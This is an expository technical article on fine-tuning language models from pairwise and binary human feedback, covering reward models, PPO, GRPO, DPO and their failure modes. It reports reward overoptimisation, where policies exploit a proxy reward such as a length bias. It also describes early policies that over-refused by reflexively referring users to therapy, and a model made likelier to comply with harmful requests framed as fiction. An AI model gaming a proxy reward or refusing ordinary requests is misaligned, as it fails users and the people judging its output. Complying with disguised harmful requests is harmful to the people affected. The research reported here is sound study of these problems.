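# Methods for fine-tuning language models from binary and pairwise human feedback

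## How a language model is trained on human judgements

Preference training is a family of methods for adjusting a language model with stored judgements of its responses. A judgement can be a comparison ("A is better than B") or a single mark ("good" or "bad"). Developers apply these methods after pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns language and most of its knowledge by predicting the next word in a very large body of text. A model that has only been pretrained continues text, and a plausible continuation of a question is not always an answer. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) point out in *Speech and Language Processing* that there are limits to what we can expect from a model trained only to predict the next word. Judgements help because people can often recognise a good response much faster than they can write one or define one with a rule.

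### What a language model computes

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To produce a response, software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats.

The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a model gives the three tokens of a response probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the response has probability 0.1. Real responses run to hundreds of tokens, and the products become extremely small (a hundred tokens at 0.5 each give about 8 × 10⁻³¹), so practitioners add the natural logarithms of the token probabilities instead. The sum is the log-probability of the response, measured in nats. For the three-token response, it is −0.69 − 1.39 − 0.22 = −2.30.

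A language model defines a probability distribution over all possible responses to a prompt. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and write it as π. Training changes the model's weights to make some responses more likely and others less likely.

### Why example responses are not enough

The plainest way to do this is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Someone collects prompts with example responses, and training raises the log-probability of each example. For a prompt x and a response y, the loss is simply

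loss = −log π(y | x)

which for the three-token response above is 2.30. Training pushes it towards zero.

This loss falls only when the example becomes more likely. Training on a bad response therefore makes the policy produce it more often, and the policy learns nothing from a bad response that is left out. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Gao, Song et al., 2024) describes nearly every training method as moving the weights along the gradient of a response's log-probability, multiplied by a coefficient that sets the direction and size of the step. In SFT the coefficient is always 1. In a common variant, developers sample many responses, discard the bad ones and fine-tune on the rest, so a bad response gets a coefficient of zero. A method needs a negative coefficient to learn from a bad response.

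If we only flipped the sign of the training objective for bad responses, training could lower their log-probability forever, because a log-probability has no lower bound. Since probabilities must sum to one, the probability a bad response loses goes to other text, which may well be gibberish. Much of the difference between preference methods is in how they set and limit this downward push.

There is good evidence that bad responses are worth including in training data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). After SFT, the researchers tried more SFT on reasoning text from a stronger model, Qwen3 32B, which made their own model worse. They then paired Qwen3 32B's responses with much poorer ones from the tiny Qwen3 0.6B and trained on the contrast, which improved the model even though copying the stronger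 model's responses had stopped helping.

### A pair and a label for the same prompt

Take the prompt "Why does bread go stale faster in the fridge?" and two invented responses. Response A is "Cold makes the starch in bread recrystallise faster, and that firms the crumb." Response B is "Fridges are dry, so the bread loses its water." An annotator could leave either of these records:

| Kind of record | Responses stored | Judgement stored |
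|---|---|---|
| Preference pair | A and B | A chosen, B rejected |
| Binary label | A only | desirable |

The pair doesn't record how good either response was. The data is the same whether the annotator thought both were excellent and A slightly better, or both were poor and A less annoying. With a binary label, the missing information is the threshold the annotator used. A home baker might mark A desirable, while a food chemist might reject it as too thin. A lenient annotator could mark both A and B desirable, and then the labels would give no way to rank them.

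Binary labels can only sometimes be converted into pairwise preferences. If response A is labelled desirable and response B undesirable, A is preferred to B, but if both are labelled desirable, the labels don't determine which is preferred. Pairwise preferences can't be converted into binary labels, however many there are, because an undesirable response can win every comparison if the alternatives are worse.

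Neither format records the reason for a judgement, so training can reward behaviour that nobody meant to teach. Ai2 reported in September 2026 that preference training had improved Olmo's general capabilities but had also made it more likely to comply with harmful requests, such as requests for dangerous instructions presented as fiction. The interpretability company Goodfire traced part of this unintended change to pairs in which the chosen response went along with a harmful request and the rejected one discouraged answering. These pairs were mixed in with hundreds of thousands of other examples.

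### Measuring how far the policy has moved

Most preference methods keep a second model at hand. The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the language model, usually from just before preference training. It supplies the baseline for the log-ratio of a response:

log-ratio = log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)

Suppose the reference model gives response A a log-probability of −42 nats and response B a log-probability of −38. After training, the policy gives A −40 and B −41. The log-ratio of A is +2, so A is now about 7.4 times as likely as before (e² ≈ 7.4). The log-ratio of B is −3, so B is now about a twentieth as likely as before. B was more likely at first, partly because it is shorter, but subtracting the reference log-probabilities removes this initial difference and leaves only the change from training.

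A log-ratio describes a single response. To measure how far the whole distribution has drifted, researchers average the log-ratio over responses sampled from the policy. This average is the KL divergence, KL(π ‖ π_ref), which is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and positive otherwise. Because the responses are sampled from the policy, the divergence increases quickly if the policy starts producing text to which the reference model gives almost no probability. It increases much less if the policy stops producing a response that the reference model would have produced.

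### The objective that the methods share

Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the core aim as optimising a proxy reward for human preferences together with a penalty on distance. In symbols, training looks for the policy that maximises

average reward r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the averages run over the prompts and over the policy's own responses, and r is a numerical score for a response. Beta (β) governs how strongly the penalty holds the policy to the reference model. The important word in Lambert's description is "proxy". The reward is an estimate of what people like, and a policy under enough pressure will drift towards responses that score well on the estimate and that people don't like at all.

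The trade-off between reward and the KL penalty can be seen in a toy case where a prompt has only two possible responses, A with a reward of 1 and B with a reward of 0. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and beta is 0.5. A policy identical to the reference model has an expected reward of 0.5 and no penalty. The best policy gives A a probability of 0.88. Its expected reward is 0.88 and its KL divergence is 0.33 nats, which leaves 0.72 after subtracting beta times the divergence. A policy that always produces A has an expected reward of 1, but its KL divergence of 0.69 nats reduces the total to 0.65. With the same rewards, lowering beta to 0.1 makes the best policy nearly deterministic, with a probability of more than 99.99% for A, while raising beta to 2 keeps it close to the reference model, at about 62%.

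Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) optimises this objective using a separately trained reward model that computes r. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) rewrites the same objective as a loss on preference pairs, so it needs no separate reward model. A few later methods do not use a reference model.

### From comparisons to scores

The objective needs a score for each response, and a preference pair contains only a winner and a loser. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. It assumes that every response has a score s, and that the chance of one beating another depends only on the difference:

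P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

With equal scores, the chance is 50%. A gap of 1 between the scores gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The usual Elo formula in chess has the same curve. A gap of 1 here corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

Scores of 1 and 0 predict exactly the same choices as scores of 101 and 100. Pairwise comparisons therefore determine only the differences between scores, not the absolute quality of each response.

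The formula also assumes that a single scale can represent people's preferences. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the formula requires A to beat C 88% of the time, because the gaps between scores add. But annotators may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, judging each pair on a different quality, and no set of scores can reproduce that cycle. The scores also hide disagreement between annotators. If half of them firmly want short responses and the other half firmly want long ones, the fitted gap between a short and a long response is near zero, just as it would be if nobody cared about length.

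### Where preference training stands in 2025 and 2026

Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, trace how the place of these methods in the full training pipeline has changed considerably. OpenAI's InstructGPT set the classic order in 2022, with SFT first, then a reward model, then reinforcement learning against it. By late 2024, an open recipe called Tülu 3 used SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the response, for instance by comparing a mathematical result with the known answer or running code against tests. In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 made this kind of reinforcement learning the centre of the pipeline.

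Olmo 3 follows the Tülu 3 order, and because Ai2 published the data and the intermediate models, outsiders can see what each stage contributed. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, Ettinger and colleagues used about 2.25 million examples for SFT, up to 200,000 preference pairs for DPO, and about 105,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. Their scores after each stage include these:

| Benchmark | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning (Olmo 3) | Longer reinforcement learning (Olmo 3.1) |
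|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFEval (following explicit instructions) | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat, scored by an AI judge) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

DPO raised mathematics and programming scores by several points, but its largest gain was in chat. Reinforcement learning then reduced that gain, and the longer run erased it entirely. Scores on AlpacaEval vary by about 1.2 points between repeated runs, so chance is unlikely to explain these changes. Instruction-following fell after DPO and rose well above that level after reinforcement learning. Ettinger and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning gained more when it started from the DPO model than when it started straight from SFT, which is probably the best argument for keeping the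 DPO stage. DPO was also much faster. A full sweep of its learning rates took about 18 hours, while the first reinforcement learning runs took roughly five days and the extension another 21.

No person compared the responses in the preference pairs for this model. The larger Qwen model's response counted as the chosen one because that model is stronger overall. About a fifth of the reinforcement learning prompts were general chat, for which a language model scored the responses instead of an automatic check. The team also dropped the KL penalty during reinforcement learning and saw no instability or over-optimisation as a result. A policy has fewer ways to exploit a test suite than to exploit an estimate of human preferences, which makes this result less surprising.

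Other developers arrange the stages differently. According to *Represented but misread* (2026), the open model Apertus 1.5 went through SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO and then a final alignment stage.

Reinforcement learning now dominates at the largest laboratories. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, reproduces estimates by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis of how Anthropic and OpenAI together use their computing. The share for post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, rises from 5% at the start of 2024 to 55% at the end of 2026, while pretraining falls from 67% to 7%. The later quarters are projections, and the figures don't separate rewards based on exact checks from those based on judgements. Lambert adds that current reinforcement learning relies heavily on AI graders wherever no exact check exists, so some of that 55% is a form of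 preference training.

In the newest pipelines, developers train several copies of a model, each on one domain, and then merge their abilities into a single student by on-policy distillation. The student writes a response, one of these specialists, acting as teacher, computes its own probability for each token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Training again minimises a KL divergence, with the teacher in place of the reference model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes merging more than ten such teachers. For tasks without a checkable answer, DeepSeek dropped the conventional reward model, which requires extensive human annotation. Instead, the policy itself grades responses against written rubrics, and this needed only a small set of human annotations.

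NVIDIA kept more of the older methods. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), one of the teachers for the Super model is an "alignment teacher", trained mainly by RLHF on data that includes newly collected preferences. It handled 20% of the prompts in the first round of distillation and 30% in the second, which aimed partly at chat quality. A frozen copy of the student's starting point, effectively a reference model, handled 5% in the first round and 10% in the second. The smaller Lightning model went through SFT and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, but had no preference stage.

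## Training a reward model on comparisons, then applying reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning from human feedback has two stages. The first uses preference pairs to train a reward model that can score any response, including ones that nobody has compared. The second uses those scores to train the policy on its own outputs. OpenAI and Anthropic developed this approach for language models between 2020 and 2022, and many later methods simplify it or replace part of it.

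### Fitting the reward model

A reward model is usually a copy of the SFT model with a new last layer, which outputs a single number, the score r(x, y), instead of token probabilities. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained theirs with what is now the standard loss for a preference pair:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

Here σ is the logistic curve of the Bradley-Terry model, so the loss is the negative log of the probability the model assigned to the annotator's choice. Suppose the reward model gives response A on stale bread a score of 1.2 and response B a score of 0.4. From this gap of 0.8, the model predicts that annotators will choose A 69% of the time. The loss is 0.37 if the annotator chose A and 1.17 if the annotator chose B, and the gradient on the scores is more than twice as large in the second case. A pair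 that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin has almost no effect on training.

Annotators can produce many pairs at once by ranking. For InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had labellers rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. Ranking four responses produces 6 pairs, and ranking nine produces 36. Pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Putting every pair from a ranking into the same training step prevented the overfitting. It also took less computation, because the model processed each response only once.

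Even a well-trained reward model is often wrong about individual pairs. Ouyang and colleagues' models predicted the choices of the labellers whose comparisons they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other labellers 69.6% of the time. These rates are close to the rate at which the labellers agreed with one another, about 73%. Systematic errors matter more than random ones. Stiennon and colleagues asked people to improve summaries with small edits, then checked which version scored higher. When the edit made the summary shorter, their larger reward model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76.4% of the time. The model had a bias towards length, which reinforcement learning can amplify.

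### Updating the policy

The second stage needs prompts but no new labels. The policy writes a response to each prompt in a batch, the reward model scores it, and the software subtracts the KL penalty:

total reward = r(x, y) − β × log-ratio

A response's total reward is its score minus beta times its log-ratio. If response A has a score of 1.2 and a log-ratio of +2, and beta is 0.1, its total reward is 1.2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.0. Averaged over many responses, the total reward is the shared objective of reward minus divergence.

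A reward of 1.0 is good on a prompt where the policy usually gets 0.3 and bad on one where it usually gets 2. Training therefore uses the advantage, which is the total reward minus a baseline. In the classic set-up, the baseline comes from a value model, a separate network that predicts the response's total reward from the text so far. A positive advantage raises the log-probability of the sampled tokens, and a negative one lowers it.

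Sampling text is slow, so it pays to take several gradient steps on each batch. After the first step, though, the responses come from a slightly outdated policy, and repeated steps can move a token's probability much further than one sample justifies. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, developed for robotics and video games, limits this by clipping. Let ρ be the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy sampled it. PPO maximises

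min(ρ × advantage, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage)

where clip replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. With ε = 0.2 the range runs from 0.8 to 1.2, and there are four cases outside it:

| Advantage | Ratio ρ | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Minimum | Effect on the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | no further push up |
| +1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | still a push up |
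| −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | no further push down |
| −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | still a push down |

Clipping removes the gradient once a token's probability has moved far enough in the intended direction, but a token whose probability has moved the wrong way still gets a correction. Schulman and colleagues compared PPO with and without clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with ε = 0.2 and −0.39 without clipping, where a very low score on one task made the average negative.

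Clipping compares the policy with its version from a few steps earlier. It doesn't replace the KL penalty, because the policy can drift far from the reference model in many small steps.

### Four models in memory, and then fewer

The classic set-up holds four models in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. In Stiennon and colleagues' experiments, all four were the same size. At two bytes per weight, four models of 6.7 billion parameters take up about 54 gigabytes, before counting the gradients and optimiser data for the two being trained. The team kept the policy and value model separate, even though sharing weights would have saved memory, because updates to the value estimate could damage a shared policy early in training. For the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, partly to save compute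 and partly because training a larger one could be unstable.

Later algorithms remove the value model, which is typically as large as the policy, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) adds that the value model is hard to train when only the last token of a response receives a reward, as is usual with language models. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced one of these algorithms, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Like REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt and computes the baseline from their rewards.

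Suppose four responses to a prompt have rewards of 1.0, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. RLOO subtracts the average of the other three rewards from each one, so the best response has an advantage of 1.0 − 0.33 = +0.67 and the worst has −0.53. GRPO subtracts the average of all four, 0.5, and divides by their standard deviation, 0.32, which gives +1.54 and −1.23. Both methods give the second response an advantage of zero. If all four rewards were equal, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the prompt. Lambert considers the two algorithms closely related, with the main differences being where the KL penalty enters and whether they use PPO's clipping, which GRPO keeps.

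Removing the value model does not necessarily reduce quality. In *Back to Basics* (2024), plain REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method from 1992, beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate on every combination of dataset and base model tested, and RLOO beat both PPO and DPO. This is probably because PPO's safeguards were designed for policies that start from random behaviour, whereas a language model already writes sensible text after SFT.

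GRPO still needs rewards, but where a program can check the response, it doesn't need a reward model either. According to Lambert, many reasoning recipes also turn off the KL penalty, as Ai2 did for Olmo 3. That removes the need for a reference model, so the policy is the only model left.

### From summaries to assistants

Stiennon and colleagues, at OpenAI, tested the method on one task, summarising Reddit posts. They collected 64,832 comparisons and measured how often people preferred a model's summary to the one the post's author wrote. Their 1.3-billion-parameter policy won 61% of the time, while a model about ten times larger, trained only by SFT, won 43%. The 6.7-billion-parameter policy did better still. Part of its lead came from writing longer summaries, but it won about 65% of the time even after a correction for length. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) later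 reproduced the work with openly available Pythia models.

InstructGPT extended the method to prompts from OpenAI's customers. About 40 contractors wrote example responses for SFT and ranked model responses to 33,000 prompts. Each ranking covered four to nine responses, which implies between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3, the pretrained model it started from, 85% of the time, but that figure includes the benefit of SFT. They preferred it about 73% of the time to a model of the same size that had only gone through SFT, which better measures what the preference stage added. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter version to the full-size GPT-3. Scores on some standard language benchmarks fell during reinforcement learning, but Ouyang and colleagues recovered much of the loss by mixing in pretraining text.

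For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic collected about 162,000 comparisons from crowdworkers chatting with models of up to 52 billion parameters. The workers chose the more helpful response in 118,000 comparisons, and in the other 44,000 they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response. For about five weeks, the team retrained the reward model and the policy roughly weekly. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting model to one trained without these updates, even with the same total amount of data, which was an early sign that fresh responses help. They also preferred the final model's responses to those of hired professional writers about 57% of the time. The crowdworkers' judgements were noisy, since Anthropic's researchers agreed with them on only about 63% of comparisons.

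Some earlier policies in that project recommended therapy or professional help to users who expressed any displeasure. A refusal or referral was enough for a high harmlessness score, and because workers had always picked the more harmful response, the data contained little guidance on how to reply thoughtfully to a harmful request. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had optimised too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness.

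### Overoptimisation

The general problem is overoptimisation, in which the learned score keeps rising as training continues while true quality peaks and then falls. Stiennon and colleagues saw this in 2020 when they trained a series of policies with progressively weaker KL penalties. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavy optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

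Measuring the whole curve with people would take an enormous number of judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, whose scores they defined as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs and trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. For the optimisation, they used both PPO and best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

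If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score follows these curves:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

The coefficient a sets the early gain, and b sets how fast overoptimisation reduces it. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2.5, where the gold score is 1.25, and returns to zero at d = 5. The peak corresponds to a divergence of 6.25 nats, or picking the best of about 1,400 responses. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held at n = 60,000.

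Larger proxy models had a smaller b, so they tolerated more optimisation. Larger policies gained less from optimisation but peaked at about the same divergence. The KL penalty gave no better gold score at a given divergence and worked much like stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. They attribute the fall in gold score mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer responses were usually better in that data, the reward model can learn that longer is always better, and the policy's responses keep growing after extra length stops improving them. The experiment leaves out the error that arises when what people mark as better differs from what they actually want.

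Direct methods also overoptimize, even though they have no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries with DPO and two related losses, IPO and SLiC, at seven settings of beta. Win rates, as judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell as the models diverged further from the reference model. The runs with the weakest constraint often peaked after only a quarter of the data. The smallest model declined most, while the largest showed little or no decline when trained with IPO.

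Their explanation is that preference pairs leave too much of the policy undetermined. For example, if three responses are equally likely under the reference model and two annotators disagree about the first two, the DPO loss is at its minimum whenever the policy makes those two equally likely. A policy that gives them 50% each minimizes the loss, but so does one that gives them 1% each and puts 98% on the third response, which nobody has judged.

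One way to contain the problem is to keep renewing the reward model, as Anthropic did. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that covering the same distance d in k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds b × d × log k to the final gold score. Another is to match the amount of optimisation to the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the achievable gain that grows roughly in proportion to

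√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. The reasoning treats optimisation as picking the best of many random draws. A budget of K nats is roughly enough to pick the best of eᴷ responses, but M comparisons can carry information about at most 2M of them, so beyond a certain point extra divergence only exploits the reward model's errors. The budget should therefore grow with log M, which is slow. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million roughly doubles the divergence that the data can support and raises the achievable gain by about 40%.

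To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the predicted √log M curve fitted the peak gold scores with an R² of 0.992, against 0.803 for √M. Because log M reached 0.990, the slow growth is much better established than the exact shape of the curve. The trend held when noise changed about a third of the labels. The tests selected or reweighted responses from a fixed pool and used no human labels, so it remains open whether the rule gives the right budget for actually training a policy.

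### What the method needs

This method first requires enough comparisons to train a reward model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models of every size were barely better than chance below about 2,000 comparisons. Making four passes over the same data didn't help, but using four times as much data did. Above that level, accuracy improves steadily but modestly. Stiennon and colleagues gained about 1.1 percentage points each time they doubled the data between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. A team that can't afford this many human comparisons may be able to use ratings from its product's users or have an AI model do the comparing.

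Sampling also takes a lot of computing. Reinforcement learning for the 6.7-billion-parameter summariser took about 320 GPU-days. RLOO and GRPO reduce memory use, but they need several responses to every prompt, so generating text still takes a lot of computing.

The score must also stay valid on responses that the reward model has never seen, and Bai and colleagues devised a simple check for this. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised the policy against only one of them. The two scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples and then separated, with the model not used for optimisation giving the lower score. This check catches errors specific to one half of the data. If annotators in both halves favour long or confident responses, both reward models will learn the same bias and their scores will keep rising together, so people still need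 to compare the policy's latest responses.

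## Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs with a single loss, much as SFT trains it on examples. It uses no separate reward model, and the policy generates no responses during training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method, deriving it from the objective that RLHF optimises, which is average reward minus beta times the KL divergence. That objective has an exact solution, from which the reward can be recovered.

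### Deriving the loss

For a single prompt x, maximising the objective is the same as minimising the average, over the policy's own responses, of

log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) − r(x, y) / β

The reward can move inside the logarithm, where it multiplies the reference probability by exp(r / β). These products don't sum to one over all responses, but dividing them by their sum, Z(x), turns them into a proper probability distribution:

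π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimise is now KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). The term log Z(x) does not depend on π, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π* is the optimal policy.

This agrees with the earlier toy case, where responses A and B had rewards of 1 and 0, the reference model gave each a probability of 0.5, and beta was 0.5. The products are 0.5 × e² = 3.69 for A and 0.5 × e⁰ = 0.5 for B. Their sum, Z, is 4.19, so A gets a probability of 3.69 / 4.19 = 0.88, as before.

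For a real language model, nobody can compute Z, because it is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ responses of exactly ten tokens. DPO gets round this by solving the equation for the reward:

r(x, y) = β × log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β × log Z(x)

In the toy case this gives 0.28 + 0.72 = 1 for A and −0.72 + 0.72 = 0 for B. The second term is the same for both responses because it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so the term containing Z cancels, and the chance that annotators prefer the chosen response is

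σ(β × log-ratio of chosen − β × log-ratio of rejected)

The last step is to put the policy in training in place of π* and make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible:

loss = −log σ(β × log-ratio of chosen − β × log-ratio of rejected)

This is the reward model's loss from the previous section, with the score replaced by the implicit reward, which is beta times the log-ratio.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy, so Z can be cancelled without affecting either. Among reward functions that differ only by such constants, DPO represents the one for which Z equals 1. Rafailov and colleagues also give a version of DPO for rankings of more than two responses.

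### What the equivalence assumes

In theory, DPO produces the same policy as RLHF with a perfectly fitted reward model and perfect optimisation, provided annotators' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. If annotators always prefer the same response in a pair, the best-fitting difference between the two responses' scores is infinite. This criticism led to IPO, an alternative loss.

The reference model must also give every response a nonzero probability. Language models do this in principle, but Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that the implicit reward is poorly calibrated where that probability is very small.

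The derivation treats the policy as a table of probabilities in which any entry can take any value. A neural network uses the same weights for all prompts and responses, so an update for one response also changes the probabilities of others.

The equivalence also holds only at the minimum of the loss, and only if the comparisons provide enough information about the whole distribution of responses. PPO subtracts its KL penalty throughout training, whereas in DPO, according to Raheja and Pochhi, the constraint applies only at the optimal solution. Training runs seldom reach that solution. *Suan* (Cherednichenko and Klypa, 2026), a paper on safety training, argues that the form of the gradient therefore matters more than the solution training would eventually reach.

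### What each update does

Let the margin be beta times the difference between the two log-ratios. A gradient step then moves the weights in the direction

β × σ(−margin) × (gradient of log π(chosen) − gradient of log π(rejected))

The term in brackets raises the likelihood of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor σ(−margin) is the probability that the implicit rewards assign to the wrong order, so a pair that the policy still ranks wrongly gets more weight than one it already ranks correctly.

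In the stale bread example, training moved response A from −42 to −40 nats and response B from −38 to −41, for log-ratios of +2 and −3. With A chosen and beta at 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5, and the loss is −log σ(0.5) = 0.474. The table compares this with the start of training, when the policy and the reference model are identical, and with a policy that has moved the wrong way:

| Log-ratio of chosen | Log-ratio of rejected | Margin | Loss | σ(−margin) |
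|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.38 |
| −3 | +2 | −0.5 | 0.974 | 0.62 |

Beta determines how far the policy must move from the reference model before the updates become small. A predicted preference of 88% requires a margin of 2, which is a gap of 20 nats between the log-ratios when beta is 0.1, but only 4 when beta is 0.5. Training does not compute the KL divergence itself.

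The weighting also limits how far training lowers the probability of rejected responses, which could otherwise keep falling indefinitely. Rafailov and colleagues tried a simpler loss that raised the probability of chosen responses and lowered that of rejected ones without this weighting. The model degenerated, and one of its summaries was little more than the word "when" repeated.

### The 2023 experiments

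Rafailov and colleagues first tested DPO on a task with a known reward. They trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews positively, with a sentiment classifier supplying the true reward. They sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 review openings, which gave six pairs per opening. Across 22 training runs with different methods and settings, DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of KL divergence. It even beat a version of PPO that used the classifier's scores directly.

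The second task, run with the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, was the Reddit summarisation that Stiennon and colleagues had used. GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries above human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO, when both models always picked their most probable next token. More random sampling made PPO much worse and affected DPO less. Human raters who compared the two directly preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time, with a margin of error of about six points because there were only 272 responses. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries above the reference ones 36% of the time, against 26% for PPO.

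For dialogue, the team trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia on Anthropic's preference data. DPO improved on the chosen responses in the dataset and roughly matched best-of-128 sampling, which is far too slow for everyday use. The team could not make a useful comparison with PPO, because the publicly available PPO model they tried never did better than the base Pythia model.

These results made DPO popular, but they are weak evidence that it is better than well-run reinforcement learning. The models had at most 6 billion parameters, and PPO is sensitive to its settings. The experiments do show that a much simpler method could, with almost no tuning, compete with the PPO implementations of the time.

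### When the chosen response becomes less likely

Suppose training had instead lowered the log-probability of response A from −42 to −44 nats and that of response B from −38 to −45. The log-ratios would be −2 and −7. The gap would still be 5, giving the same margin of 0.5 and loss of 0.474, but response A, which the annotator chose, would be about a seventh as likely as before training.

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, measured relative to the reference model. It can therefore fall even when both responses become less likely, provided the log-probability of the rejected one drops more. The lost probability must go to other responses, and the loss has no term for those. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a drop in the average log-probability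 of the chosen responses during training while the loss is also falling.

In practice, DPO often lowers the log-probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses while widening the gap between them. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows this in a small Pythia model trained on Anthropic's data.

Displacement is often harmless. If the probability lost by response A goes to paraphrases of it, users get the same explanation in other words. Razin and colleagues call this benign displacement and suggest that it occurs in many successful uses of DPO. They call displacement catastrophic when the probability goes to much worse responses, such as ones with the opposite meaning.

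To see how little it takes, they trained models on a single prompt with one-word responses. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. After a round of SFT on the preferred words, they ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt, and repeated this with ten different prompts for each pair of words. The preferred word's probability fell by at least 0.21 at some point in every run. These are some of the largest falls during training, averaged over the runs:

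| Model | Preferred and rejected words | Probability of preferred word | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No, Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | variants of No, but also Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No, Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | variants of No, but also Yes and Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes, No | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure, Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | variants of Sure, but also Maybe, No and Never |

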